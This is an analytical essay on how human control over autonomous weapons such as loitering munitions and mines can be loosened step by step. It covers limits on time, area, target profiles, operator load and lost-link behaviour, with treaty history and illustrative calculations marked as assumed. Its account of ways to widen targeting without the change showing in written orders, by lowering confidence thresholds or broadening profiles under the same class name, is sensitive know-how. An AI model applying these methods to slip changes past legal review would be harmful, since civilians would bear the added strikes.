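# How human control over autonomous weapons can be loosened step by step

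## What people set before an autonomous weapon is used

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades. A landmine, for example, explodes when something touches or passes it, and nobody chooses the victim at that moment. Other examples are the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, the systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and some loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that can wait over an area before they attack. None of these requires artificial intelligence, though some have it.

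People control an autonomous weapon largely through limits they choose before it is used: how long it may operate, where, and against what; how many weapons one operator supervises; whether that operator can still stop an attack; and what the weapon does when it loses contact. Each limit has a setting, which is its value at a given moment, such as 30 minutes or 10 square kilometres.

Militaries still set fairly tight limits on most autonomous weapons other than landmines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, says in its October 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that militaries typically use these weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a person watching who can step in. But the ICRC also sees a trend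 towards "loosening the constraints on where, and against what" they may be used.

### Why the user does not know what the weapon will hit

With most weapons, a person picks the specific target. A gunner who fires at a tank knows which tank they are firing at. With an autonomous weapon, human involvement ends earlier. People give the weapon a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data it treats as a target, such as a shape, heat signature, speed or radar signal, and then activate it. The weapon then compares what its sensors detect with the profile and attacks when it finds a match.

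The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, attacks radars. The crew sends it to search an area, and it dives on a radar transmitting there. At launch the crew cannot be sure which radar that will be, when it will transmit, or who will be standing next to it.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats the user's uncertainty as the core problem. Because the surroundings trigger the weapon, its user does not know the exact target, time or place of the attack. This uncertainty is small for a ship's gun that operates for the few seconds of a missile attack. It is much greater for a drone that searches a valley for an hour, because soldiers can surrender and families can return to a road in that time.

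The gap matters because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges the people who plan an attack to check that the target is military, to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and to call the attack off if the facts turn out otherwise. With an autonomous weapon, they have to do most of this before activation. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack legally begins at activation, since anything inside the area that fits the profile is then in danger, even if the sensors have not found it yet. Some lawyers hold that it begins later, when the weapon detects or selects something. The ICRC also holds that it begins at activation, and concludes that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for the whole period. A longer period or a larger area means more possible strikes to foresee.

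Autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense. A missile that steers itself towards a target a person has picked falls outside the definition, and so does software that helps staff choose targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion sorts weapons by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), a Washington think tank, presented the usual version to states discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In that version, a human is "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for a person to act before it continues, and "on the loop" when the machine goes ahead by itself and the person can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of "out of the loop" that covers robots able to select targets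 and deliver force "without any human input or interaction".

Writers apply the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Boulanin and colleagues use "in the loop" for remote control, so for them a weapon with a human in the loop is not autonomous, and they count the power to authorise an attack among the "on the loop" measures. A weapon that needs a person's authorisation to attack is therefore "in the loop" for CNAS and may be "on the loop" for Boulanin and colleagues. The words "approval" and "veto" are clearer. Approval means that the weapon attacks only after a person says yes, and veto means that it attacks unless a person says no in time.

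Even with agreed meanings, the labels would be too coarse. A weapon that sits on a tank and fires at rockets flying towards it can have a human "on the loop". So can a loitering munition that searches many square kilometres for vehicles while an operator watches a video feed. The two weapons differ in time, area and the range of possible victims, but the label covers only the relationship between human and machine. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, explains that people use "autonomy" for this relationship, for the machine's complexity and for the kind of decision it automates, and that each can vary without the others.

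A weapon can also be marketed with one level of human control and used with another. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. By that account, the drone's users choose to have an operator approve each target, but they could instead let it attack unless the operator vetoes the target.

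Having a human "on the loop" doesn't guarantee much control either. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* discusses Phalanx and C-RAM, defensive guns that fire by themselves unless someone presses an abort button. If the people at the button are distracted, dead or overwhelmed with data, the gun keeps firing.

The term "out of the loop" understates the human role. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army website, objects that no weapon works without human input, because people program the conditions for an attack and then switch the weapon on. "Human-starts-the-loop" would be a better name. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology goes further, arguing that limits on operation and targets set in advance can preserve control and clear responsibility even when nobody supervises the weapon. That seems right for some cases, such as a weapon that attacks only warships in a closed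 stretch of sea. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that it holds for most fighting on land, where circumstances change quickly, and think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. Whether advance limits are enough depends on how tight they are, which the label doesn't indicate.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would consider dropping the "loop" vocabulary because it suggests continuous human oversight where there is none. He also published this criticism in War on the Rocks.

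### Three groups of controls, six limits

A better starting point is the framework in the ICRC and SIPRI report. Boulanin and colleagues divide the means of control into three groups.

The first controls are on the weapon itself. People can restrict the type and profile of its targets, the time and area of operation, and the weapon's effects, for instance through the number and kind of munitions it carries. They can also build in a fail-safe, so that the weapon stops, destroys itself or flies to a set place when it malfunctions or leaves its permitted bounds.

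Controls on the environment are meant to keep civilians away from the weapon, since it may not be able to distinguish them from targets. These controls can include an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, and a fence or warning signs on land. The record on land is poor. Civilians kept dying in minefields that armies had fenced and marked, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

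The remaining group is supervision, which the report calls human–machine interaction. It ranges from a person who weighs every target before any use of force, to one who picks from the weapon's list of targets, to one who approves the single target it proposes, to one who can only cancel what it has begun. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon in the middle of this range is in effect autonomous, whatever its makers call it, if the person approves its choices without judging them.

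The groups of settings can partly compensate for one another. If an enemy is likely to jam the radio link, supervision may fail, so the user needs a narrower target profile and a dependable fail-safe. So nobody can judge one setting in isolation. Letting a weapon search for an hour may be cautious if it attacks only warships in an empty sea, but reckless if it attacks lorries near a town.

Six limits follow from the framework:

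1. Time: how long the weapon may operate after activation.
2. Area: where it may search and attack.
3. Targets: what its target profile covers.
4. Weapons per operator: how many one person supervises at once.
5. The chance to stop an attack: whether the weapon works under approval or veto, and how long the abort window is. The abort window is the time between the moment a person can see which target the weapon has chosen and the last moment that person can stop the attack.
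6. Lost-link behaviour: what people have programmed the weapon to do when it loses contact with its operator.

The settings for time, area and targets are controls on the weapon. Lost-link behaviour is too, as a kind of fail-safe, although it matters when supervision has ended. The other two settings concern supervision. An operator needs to understand the situation and have time to act on it, and Boulanin and colleagues report that people monitor a machine less carefully when they have several to look after.

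This list has no separate limit for the environment because commanders control it mainly through their choice of area and time, though it still affects how many civilians are at risk. The list also omits the weapon's effects, because a bigger warhead makes a mistaken strike worse without leaving more of the choice to the machine. The restrictions that the ICRC now wants in a treaty include many of the same limits, but would also cap the number of attacks a weapon may make and confine its use to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

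### Loosening and breach

A loosening is a change of setting that leaves more to the weapon and less to a person. A breach is an act that a stated rule clearly forbids. The two can coincide, but they need not. Suppose an approval lets a drone search for up to an hour. A commander who goes from 20 minutes to 40 has loosened a limit and broken no rule. Going to 80 minutes would be a loosening and a breach at once. (IHL itself names no number of minutes. What it permits depends on the weapon, the place and the people in it, so a search could become unlawful well inside the hour.)

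It also matters who makes the change, and at what level. At the lowest level, a commander changes a weapon's settings in the field. Aegis, an air defence system for warships that dates from the 1970s, has four levels of autonomy. According to War on the Rocks, its commander combines them, using stricter settings for some kinds of threat than for others, depending partly on where the ship is. These options are built into the system, so switching between them requires no new weapon or policy.

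The approval, a higher level of control than the setting, is the official decision that a weapon may enter service for given uses. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the earlier ones, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The department sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". The ICRC describes a somewhat broader legal duty, under which a state must conduct a new legal review whenever a modification changes how a weapon functions or what effects it has.

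The highest level is the written rule, such as the directive itself or a treaty. Changing the rule affects every weapon under it and can change which loosenings count as breaches. If the rule-makers raise a time limit from one hour to two, the commander with the 80-minute search no longer breaches it, even though the drone and the valley are the same.

### An invented weapon

Public figures for all six limits are rarely available for real weapons, so the example here is an invented loitering munition that attacks vehicles and radars unless a person vetoes the attack. All the numbers in the table are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

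| Illustration only: assumed values | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| Area | 10 km² | 15 km² | 22.5 km² |
| Targets | Radars and tanks | All military vehicles | Any vehicle near a military position |
| Chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target | 2% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Munitions per operator | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Chance that the operator stops a mistaken attack while the link works | 80% | 60% | 40% |
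| Link to the operator | Must hold throughout | May fail once the weapon has chosen a target | May fail before the weapon has chosen a target |

Time and area grow by half at each stage, and the number of munitions per operator doubles. Two rows show assumed results of the settings. The chance of a mistake rises because the profile widens. Few civilian vehicles resemble a tank, but a baker's van can easily pass near a military position. The operator's chance of stopping a mistaken attack falls because the same person has more munitions to watch.

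In the last row, the munition at stage 1 breaks off if it loses contact. At stage 2, it may finish an attack without contact if it chose the target while the operator could still see the choice. At stage 3, it may keep searching without contact, choose a vehicle and strike it, and the operator learns of the choice afterwards or not at all. While the link works, a person is watching and can refuse an attack at every stage, so "on the loop" describes all three.

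## How long it may operate and how wide an area it may search

The time an autonomous weapon may operate and the area it may search together determine how much it can encounter before a person looks again. A commander can technically respect either limit and still leave far more to the weapon than someone would expect from the number alone.

### What to measure

A time limit usually runs from activation. Duration, meaning the time since a person last judged the situation where the weapon may attack, is a better guide to human control. For example, a loitering munition might fly for 40 minutes to reach a valley with its warhead switched off. An operator then studies the valley through its camera and sets it to search by itself for 20 minutes. The flight lasts an hour, but the duration never exceeds 20 minutes. Boulanin and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest that a weapon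 may need less supervision on its way to the target area than when it is armed and searching there. A landmine's duration can be decades, although it has no flight time.

A commander's judgement also depends on how recent the information behind it is. A commander who launches at noon based on photographs taken at dawn is using information that is already several hours old. The ICRC interprets the law as requiring commanders to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions they issue beforehand are not a sufficient precaution by themselves.

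Area means the ground or sea where an attack may happen, whereas range is the distance a weapon can travel from its launcher. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 km to hit one bunker has a long range but almost no area. The area is more worrying when a drone takes off beside a village and searches every street, even though its range is short. Boulanin and colleagues mention no-strike lists, which let users exclude schools, hospitals or places where civilians are likely to be. These limits depend on navigation, so if an enemy feeds the weapon false satellite signals, it may miscalculate its position and attack outside the area the commander approved.

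The search area grows with the square of its radius, so doubling the radius quadruples the area. The invented munition's 10 km² at stage 1 is a circle with a radius of about 1.8 km, and twice that radius would give 40 km². An officer who asks to extend the stage 1 radius by about 900 metres is asking to more than double the area, to the 22.5 km² of stage 3.

### Why the commander's picture goes stale

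Before activating the weapon, a commander has some idea of where the enemy is, which roads civilians use, and which houses have people in them. In a larger area, this knowledge is less complete from the start because more will escape attention. The longer the weapon operates, the more outdated the knowledge becomes. The ICRC holds that the likelihood and scale of changes increase with the size of the area, the duration, and how quickly the situation on the ground develops.

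The most obvious change is that civilians arrive, but a target can also lose its military character without moving. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way, and a weapon that matches shapes or heat signatures can't detect when that use has ended. A house that troops have left raises the same problem.

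The reasons for a strike can also stop being valid over time. Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, requires comparing that harm with the military gain, which depends on what else is happening in the war. The ICRC accepts that a commander may sometimes assess several strikes together, for instance when loitering munitions attack radars as part of one operation against an air defence system. But it insists that such an operation must be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes that aren't part of one operation each need their own justification, and a long patrol over a wide area seems more likely to lead to such strikes.

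Supervision only partly makes up for a long duration. People lose concentration during a long watch, so Boulanin and colleagues want systems that operate for long periods to have narrower target profiles, smaller areas and dependable fail-safes as well. They also see an ethical problem, because more time and distance between the decision and the strike weaken the link between what a person intended and what happened, and make it easier for that person to feel that the machine was responsible.

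### How often someone new arrives

If civilian vehicles resembling the invented munition's targets enter its search area at an average rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour, the average number of arrivals is that rate multiplied by the area and the search time. Vehicles that set out from a farm or garage inside the area also count as arrivals. At stage 1 the munition searches 10 km² for half an hour, so the average number of arrivals is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25.

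An average of 0.25 does not mean a 25 percent chance that someone comes, because sometimes two or three vehicles come. To find the chance, split the half hour into 30 minutes. In each minute the chance of an arrival is about 0.25 ÷ 30, or 0.8 percent, so the chance of no arrival is about 99.2 percent. For the area to stay free of newcomers, all 30 minutes must pass without one, and multiplying the 30 chances together gives about 78 percent. With ever shorter slices of time, the result approaches e^(−0.25), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The chance that at least one vehicle enters is therefore:

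1 − e^(−0.05 × area × hours)

| Illustration only: assumed values | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 10 km² | 15 km² | 22.5 km² |
| Time without a new human judgement | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours | 1.125 hours |
| Average number of arrivals | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| Chance of at least one arrival | 22% | 43% | 72% |

The time and area limits each grow by half at each step. Because these increases multiply, the average number of arrivals grows by a factor of 2.25 per step, or about fivefold over both steps. The chance of at least one arrival rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 100 percent. By stage 3, a commander who saw no such vehicle at the start should expect one to have arrived by the end.

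The formula rests on two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that arrivals rise in proportion to area. If all the vehicles came from outside, arrivals would rise with the length of the boundary instead, and the three chances would be about 22, 37 and 57 percent, which is a slower but still large increase. The second is that vehicles arrive independently, but families fleeing a battle often travel in convoy. For the same average number of vehicles, convoys make it less likely that anyone arrives, but they put more people at risk when a convoy does arrive.

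The munition also has to mistake an arriving civilian vehicle for a target before it attacks. The calculation leaves out civilians whom the commander overlooked at the start. It holds the arrival rate constant to isolate the effect of time and area, but a broader target profile would raise the rate because more civilian vehicles would resemble a target.

### Treaties that put a number on time

States have already agreed on limits to how long some unattended weapons, namely mines, may stay dangerous. The oldest limit is one hour.

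Navies first used sea mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many mines broke loose and drifted down the coast of neutral China. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation reported that the mines had killed between five and six hundred civilians. In *Mines*, a short essay on these early autonomous weapons, the historian Dunley writes that Britain wanted a complete ban but Germany and the United States blocked it.

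The compromise was Hague Convention VIII. The text on the U.S. State Department's website forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Control may end later than the moment of laying, but for a simple mine dropped overboard the two moments are practically the same. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), which summarises a workshop of legal experts, explains that the hour allowed a warship to drop mines behind it to escape a pursuer, while exposing peaceful ships to the danger only briefly.

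The rest of the convention is looser. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break free, but while they stay anchored, the parties promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". Countries that did not yet own suitable mines had to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it, so on a strict reading, it has not applied in any war since 1907.

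The 1907 convention did badly in the world wars. Germany laid mines from the start of the war in 1914 with little regard for neutral ships. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, called mines "a hellish device". Yet Dunley reports that within weeks the cabinet was discussing how to use them specifically against neutral vessels, and that in October Asquith ordered mining "on a Napoleonic scale". Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concludes that the mining campaigns of both wars showed that the 1907 controls were insufficient. An article in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, an American association, calls those controls largely unenforceable and notes that drifting contact mines still appeared occasionally in the Second World War. These are mostly verdicts on the convention as a whole, and it is less clear how often navies broke the one-hour rule itself.

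The rule has nevertheless survived as law. Chatham House and Pedrozo's *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* (2024) both treat the convention as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. Pedrozo applies it to mines seen in the Black Sea. Lawyers disagree about which mines it covers. Chatham House holds that it covers only contact mines and that newer types fall under the general customary law of armed conflict. Plotnikov (2025) argues that its rules extend to influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure without being touched. Letts's *Beyond Hague VIII* (2014) cites a broader principle from a manual on naval warfare, that whoever lays a mine must keep some control over it or be able to make it safe once control is lost. That principle would suit many autonomous weapons, but it sets no numerical limit.

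On land, Amended Protocol II of the CCW, adopted in 1996, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may stay active. At least 90 percent of the activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, typically when a battery runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. Because these limits allow for some failures, they are more realistic than the flat one-hour limit of 1907. They matter mainly for states that have not joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

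Anti-vehicle mines that armies scatter in the same way have no fixed time limit. The protocol requires, as far as feasible, a mechanism that ends the danger once the mine no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC proposes nearly the same wording for autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise and switch off. Such a limit adapts to circumstances, but it is easy to loosen because a commander can always say that the purpose continues.

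Treaties set fewer numerical limits on area. Amended Protocol II forbids armies to treat clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target, which restricts area without specifying a size. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions instead exempts weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they carry fewer than ten submunitions and each is designed to detect and attack a single object.

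### From minutes to hours in the air

None of these numbers applies to loitering munitions, and the longest-flying models can now stay up for hours longer than earlier ones. An ordinary anti-radar missile such as the American HARM flies for a few minutes, so the crew usually has a particular radar in mind. The Harpy of the early 1990s could stay up for roughly two and a half hours and travel several hundred kilometres. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises about nine hours for the later Harpy NG and the related Harop. Most loitering munitions are smaller and fly for less time. Anduril's Altius-700M, for example, stays up for around 75 minutes.

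These flight times reveal little about how long each munition operates without a human judgement. The Harop carries a camera, and an operator normally picks the target, so nine hours in the air may include only minutes without a human judgement. The Harpy NG can search for radars by itself, so it could operate without one for the whole nine hours. The duration depends on how people use the munition, which the brochure does not specify. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues found that most loitering munitions were meant to operate under supervision.

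Makers advertise endurance and range but not search area, because the user sets the area. Endurance limits how large that area can be. As a rough illustration, a munition that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 2 km wide can cover 200 km² an hour, so it could search 500 km² in two and a half hours and 1,800 km² in nine. Because a munition that can fly for nine hours can keep searching after an older one would have run out of fuel, people now have to set a limit that the engineering used to impose. A commander doesn't have to use the full nine hours, but can extend a search by changing a setting.

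### Renewed missions, moving areas and empty seas

Suppose the rules allow a 30-minute search that the operator can renew, and the operator renews it four times without studying the area again. The log shows five 30-minute periods, each within the limit, but the search has lasted two and a half hours. With the stage 1 area of 10 km², the chance that at least one civilian vehicle has entered since anyone looked is 71 percent, practically the same as at stage 3.

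Even with a real check before each renewal, the chance of a vehicle arriving during the two and a half hours would still be 71 percent. But a person could notice newcomers every half hour, and the chance that one had arrived since the last look would never exceed 22 percent. This only works if the operator can see the whole area. If the camera shows one square kilometre, the operator's information about the other nine becomes increasingly out of date. There is also a legal argument for a fresh look. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, then renewing a weapon that would otherwise stop looks much like activating it again, and the commander should have to reassess the situation.

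A moving area can also seem smaller than it is. A commander might let a munition attack anywhere within a 10 km² circle around an advancing column of troops. If the column moves 10 km in half an hour, the circle stays the same size but passes over about 46 km² of ground, and it can reach civilians who have not moved. The commander must judge every possible strike, so the relevant area is the full 46 km². A gun that protects a moving warship is an easier case because its crew can watch the surrounding sea as they go, and it fires at incoming missiles, which are unlikely to be confused with civilian vessels such as fishing boats.

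A long patrol over remote sea is the best objection to judging a weapon by its time limit alone. Suppose a munition searches 100 km² of ocean for ten hours, and civilian vessels that resemble its targets enter at an assumed rate of 0.0001 per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one arrives is about 10 percent. If a second munition searches 1 km² of a town for ten minutes, and civilian objects that resemble its targets enter at an assumed rate of 2 per square kilometre per hour, the chance is about 28 percent. The patrol at sea is safer, even though its search area multiplied by its search time is 6,000 times as large. Any numerical limit on time or area would have to account for such differences between places.

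Time still matters even where the sea is empty, however. If the munition at sea were a mine that stayed active for 30 days, the same formula would put the chance of an arrival above 99.9 percent. The sea also has to stay empty, which may require a navy to declare and enforce an exclusion zone, and the weapon has to stay within the empty area. The mines that killed Chinese civilians after 1904 had drifted away from where the warring navies had laid them.

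## What it may attack

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, which can include things its user never wanted to hit. One common type of anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kg. The army that lays it intends it for enemy soldiers, but most children and goats also weigh more than 10 kg. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg, so a child or a goat wouldn't set it off, but a school bus would.

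*Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British weapons-policy group Article 36, uses these mines to show that a profile only approximates what people intend to attack. Sensors can measure weight, heat, shape, sound or radar signals, but no sensor measures whether something belongs to an army. Designers therefore pick measurable features that usually go with the target. A weapon triggered by the sound of one particular warship will rarely respond to anything else, so its profile is a close approximation. But a munition that detects hot engines will find tractors and ambulances as well as tanks.

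Narrow profiles have a drawback too, because they can miss intended targets. If a crew covers its tank with netting and branches, the tank may no longer match the profile, and the munition flies past. A broader profile would match that tank but also more civilian vehicles, so the user would have to compensate, for instance by choosing a place without civilians.

A commander needs to know everything the target profile matches, including things it shouldn't. Article 36 points out that poor testing can hide these unintended matches. If a manufacturer tests a profile that matches hot engines only on armoured vehicles, the results will suggest that the munition attacks only armoured vehicles. Machine learning makes unintended matches harder to predict, because software trained on example images may react to features that no person would notice. It may mistake an object for a tank even when the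 object looks nothing like one to a person.

### Military by nature, or only for the moment

IHL allows an attack on an object only if it is a military objective. To qualify, the object must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

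Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military by nature. Most other objects are civilian until their location, purpose (intended future use) or current use makes them military. The ICRC gives an example of each: a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel where troops are staying temporarily.

An object's military use can end without any change that a sensor would detect. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to civilian use. A target profile that matched the bus while it carried soldiers will still match it afterwards. An object's purpose is even harder to capture in a profile, because it depends on what the enemy plans to do.

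Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes be presumed civilian in cases of doubt. In practice, a weapon that attacks every bus-shaped object near the front reverses that presumption.

Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, pose less of a problem because they don't quickly become civilian objects and tend to look different from them. The ICRC contrasts a profile for a type of enemy submarine with one for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the first, but similar trucks full of fleeing civilians would match the second.

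A strike can be unlawful even when the weapon is limited to a lawful class of target. The law professor Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that mobile rocket launchers may be military by nature, but that doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. The duty to verify a target applies to that particular object. The ICRC adds that if a commander activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, the attack is indiscriminate and therefore illegal.

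### From missiles to people

The usual order of widening runs from targets that resemble almost nothing civilian to targets that a machine can hardly tell apart from civilians.

The first targets a weapon may be allowed to attack are incoming missiles. The Phalanx gun has defended US warships since 1980, and Sari reports that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Few civilian objects fly towards a ship at the speed of a missile. Military radars come next. They can be identified by their signals, although a user still can't know who is standing beside one. Armoured vehicles are harder to attack safely, because some heavy construction machinery has a similar shape and heat pattern, and because armoured vehicles often share roads with civilian traffic.

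Widening the permitted targets from tanks to "any vehicle" also changes the legal basis for an attack. A tank is a military objective by nature, but an ordinary van is one only while an army uses it for military purposes, or in similar special circumstances. The final step is to include people, whose legal status can change within seconds.

This order reflects difficulty more than history. Landmines attacked people long before Phalanx existed, and armies used them with far fewer restrictions than they now place on most other autonomous weapons. But for those other weapons, the order roughly matches the loosening trend that the ICRC sees. Sari expects advances in AI and sensors to lead to autonomous attacks on a wider range of targets in more kinds of places.

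### Three ways to widen

The most obvious way to widen the range of targets a weapon may attack is to add a class of target. For example, an order that permitted attacks only on tanks now permits attacks on lorries too. Anyone who compares the two orders can see the change and ask about it.

People can also broaden the profile while keeping the name of the class. Suppose the enemy welds metal cages onto its tanks, and the munition no longer recognises the tanks. Engineers update the software so that "tank" includes boxy shapes with only part of a turret showing. The order still permits attacks on "tanks", but the munition now recognises the caged tanks and may also match an excavator or a loaded hay trailer.

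Mines have raised this problem for decades. States discussing anti-vehicle mines have worried about sensitive fuzes, which can make these mines almost as easy to set off as anti-personnel mines. As Article 36 explains, the two kinds differ in practice mainly in how much weight sets them off and how much explosive they contain. An army could lower a mine's trigger weight until a person could set it off, and still call it "anti-vehicle".

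The remaining method is to lower the confidence the software needs. Recognition software typically scores how well each object fits a class, for example 0.84 for "tank" on a scale from 0 to 1. The munition ignores this object if the threshold for attack is 0.9, but attacks it if the threshold is lowered to 0.8. With a lower threshold, the munition misses fewer real tanks but risks attacking more things that aren't tanks. Avoiding this trade-off requires better software or sensors.

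A typical written order doesn't show whether the weapon's target profile has been broadened or its threshold lowered, because the order names a class of target and leaves the technical details to the weapon. "Attack enemy tanks in the valley" can read the same in March and June, even if the munition attacks twice as many kinds of object by June. A software log or configuration file may record the change, but the commander and the legal adviser won't see it in the order they read. People may also seek either change because too many munitions fly past real tanks, without wanting more civilian deaths.

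A new legal review of the weapon could catch such changes, if someone decides that they require one. Article 36 suggests that if reviewers have already accepted a weapon's ability to adjust its own profiles after activation, a state could argue that later adjustments are not changes to the weapon and so need no new review. That would defeat much of the purpose of a review, since what counts as a target is central to whether the weapon is lawful.

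### Ten targets among a hundred civilian vehicles

The effect of widening depends on how many civilian vehicles are around. Suppose that, over many flights, the invented munitions encounter 10 real targets and 100 civilian vehicles. At stage 1, they recognise 90 percent of the real targets and mistake 2 percent of the civilian vehicles for targets. They therefore attack 9 real targets and 2 civilian vehicles, so about 18 percent of the vehicles they attack are civilian.

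| Illustration only: assumed values | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets recognised | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for targets | 2% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Real targets attacked, out of 10 | 9 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked, out of 100 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Share of strikes that are mistaken | 18% | 24% | 32% |

The calculation assumes that no operator vetoes an attack and that every attack hits. It also holds the number of real targets at 10, although a wider class would normally contain more.

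The share of strikes that go wrong is higher than 2 percent, because the 2 percent applies to a hundred vehicles and the 90 percent to only ten. The mistaken share at stage 1 would be about 2 percent with 10 civilian vehicles instead of 100, and 69 percent with 1,000. A manufacturer that tests the munition on equal numbers of tanks and civilian cars could therefore report excellent results for a weapon that would perform terribly on a busy road.

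The averages also obscure how bad the additional strikes are. Between stages 1 and 3, the munitions attack 0.5 more real targets and 2.5 more civilian vehicles, or five extra civilian vehicles for every extra real target. The recognition rate rises from 90 to 95 percent, so someone who tracks only that rate will see an improvement.

In the invented example, the class of targets widens at each stage. Lowering the confidence threshold could produce the same three pairs of percentages even if the orders listed only tanks.

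### The dispute over weapons aimed at people

In August 2026, the ICRC asked states to add two rules to the draft they were discussing under the CCW. One would ban autonomous weapons that respond to "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, a restriction that earlier drafts contained. The invented munition would satisfy this restriction at stages 1 and 2 but not at stage 3, where it attacks any vehicle near a military position.

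The ICRC's main argument against autonomous weapons that target people is that nobody can write a profile that identifies who is protected. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, but there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising their hands may look much like one about to shoulder it.

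Whether a civilian may be attacked can depend even on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who does it for personal gain remains protected, but one who does it to help the other side may be attacked during the theft, even though the two would look identical to a sensor.

Using these weapons in large numbers makes the problem worse. The ICRC warns that swarms of weapons that can't recognise the wounded or the surrendering could leave no survivors, and IHL forbids fighting on that basis. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would obtain such weapons. Police face stricter rules than soldiers, since human rights law permits force only as a last resort. Most autonomous weapons in use today attack objects, and the ICRC thinks a ban on those that target people would work best before militaries have developed them.

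Article 36 also objects on moral grounds to weapons that attack people because they match a pattern. It argues that such weapons reduce people to data points, which degrades soldiers as well as civilians, even if the machine makes no mistakes. A ban on weapons that target people would still allow a weapon to strike a tank and kill the people inside, because the weapon would be looking for the tank. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports a ban but warns that it would leave many other concerns about autonomous weapons unresolved.

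Opponents of new rules reply that existing law is sufficient. It prohibits attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. If a weapon can't distinguish them from lawful targets in a particular place, using it there is already illegal. If it can, opponents see no reason to ban it. This position often relies on what Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac of SIPRI (2021) call an "effects-based" view of international humanitarian law (IHL), under which militaries may use any combination of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. The competing view is that IHL also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. The SIPRI researchers found that IHL doesn't specify in general how much human involvement it requires, so neither side can settle the dispute just by citing it.

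The ICRC wants commanders to complete their legal assessment before activating the weapon. Sari argues that they can't fully verify a target at that stage, because the duty to verify applies to a specific object that nobody has identified yet. Verification is therefore divided between people and the machine, and part of it must happen after activation. If Sari is right, the confidence threshold matters legally because it sets how much certainty the final check requires.

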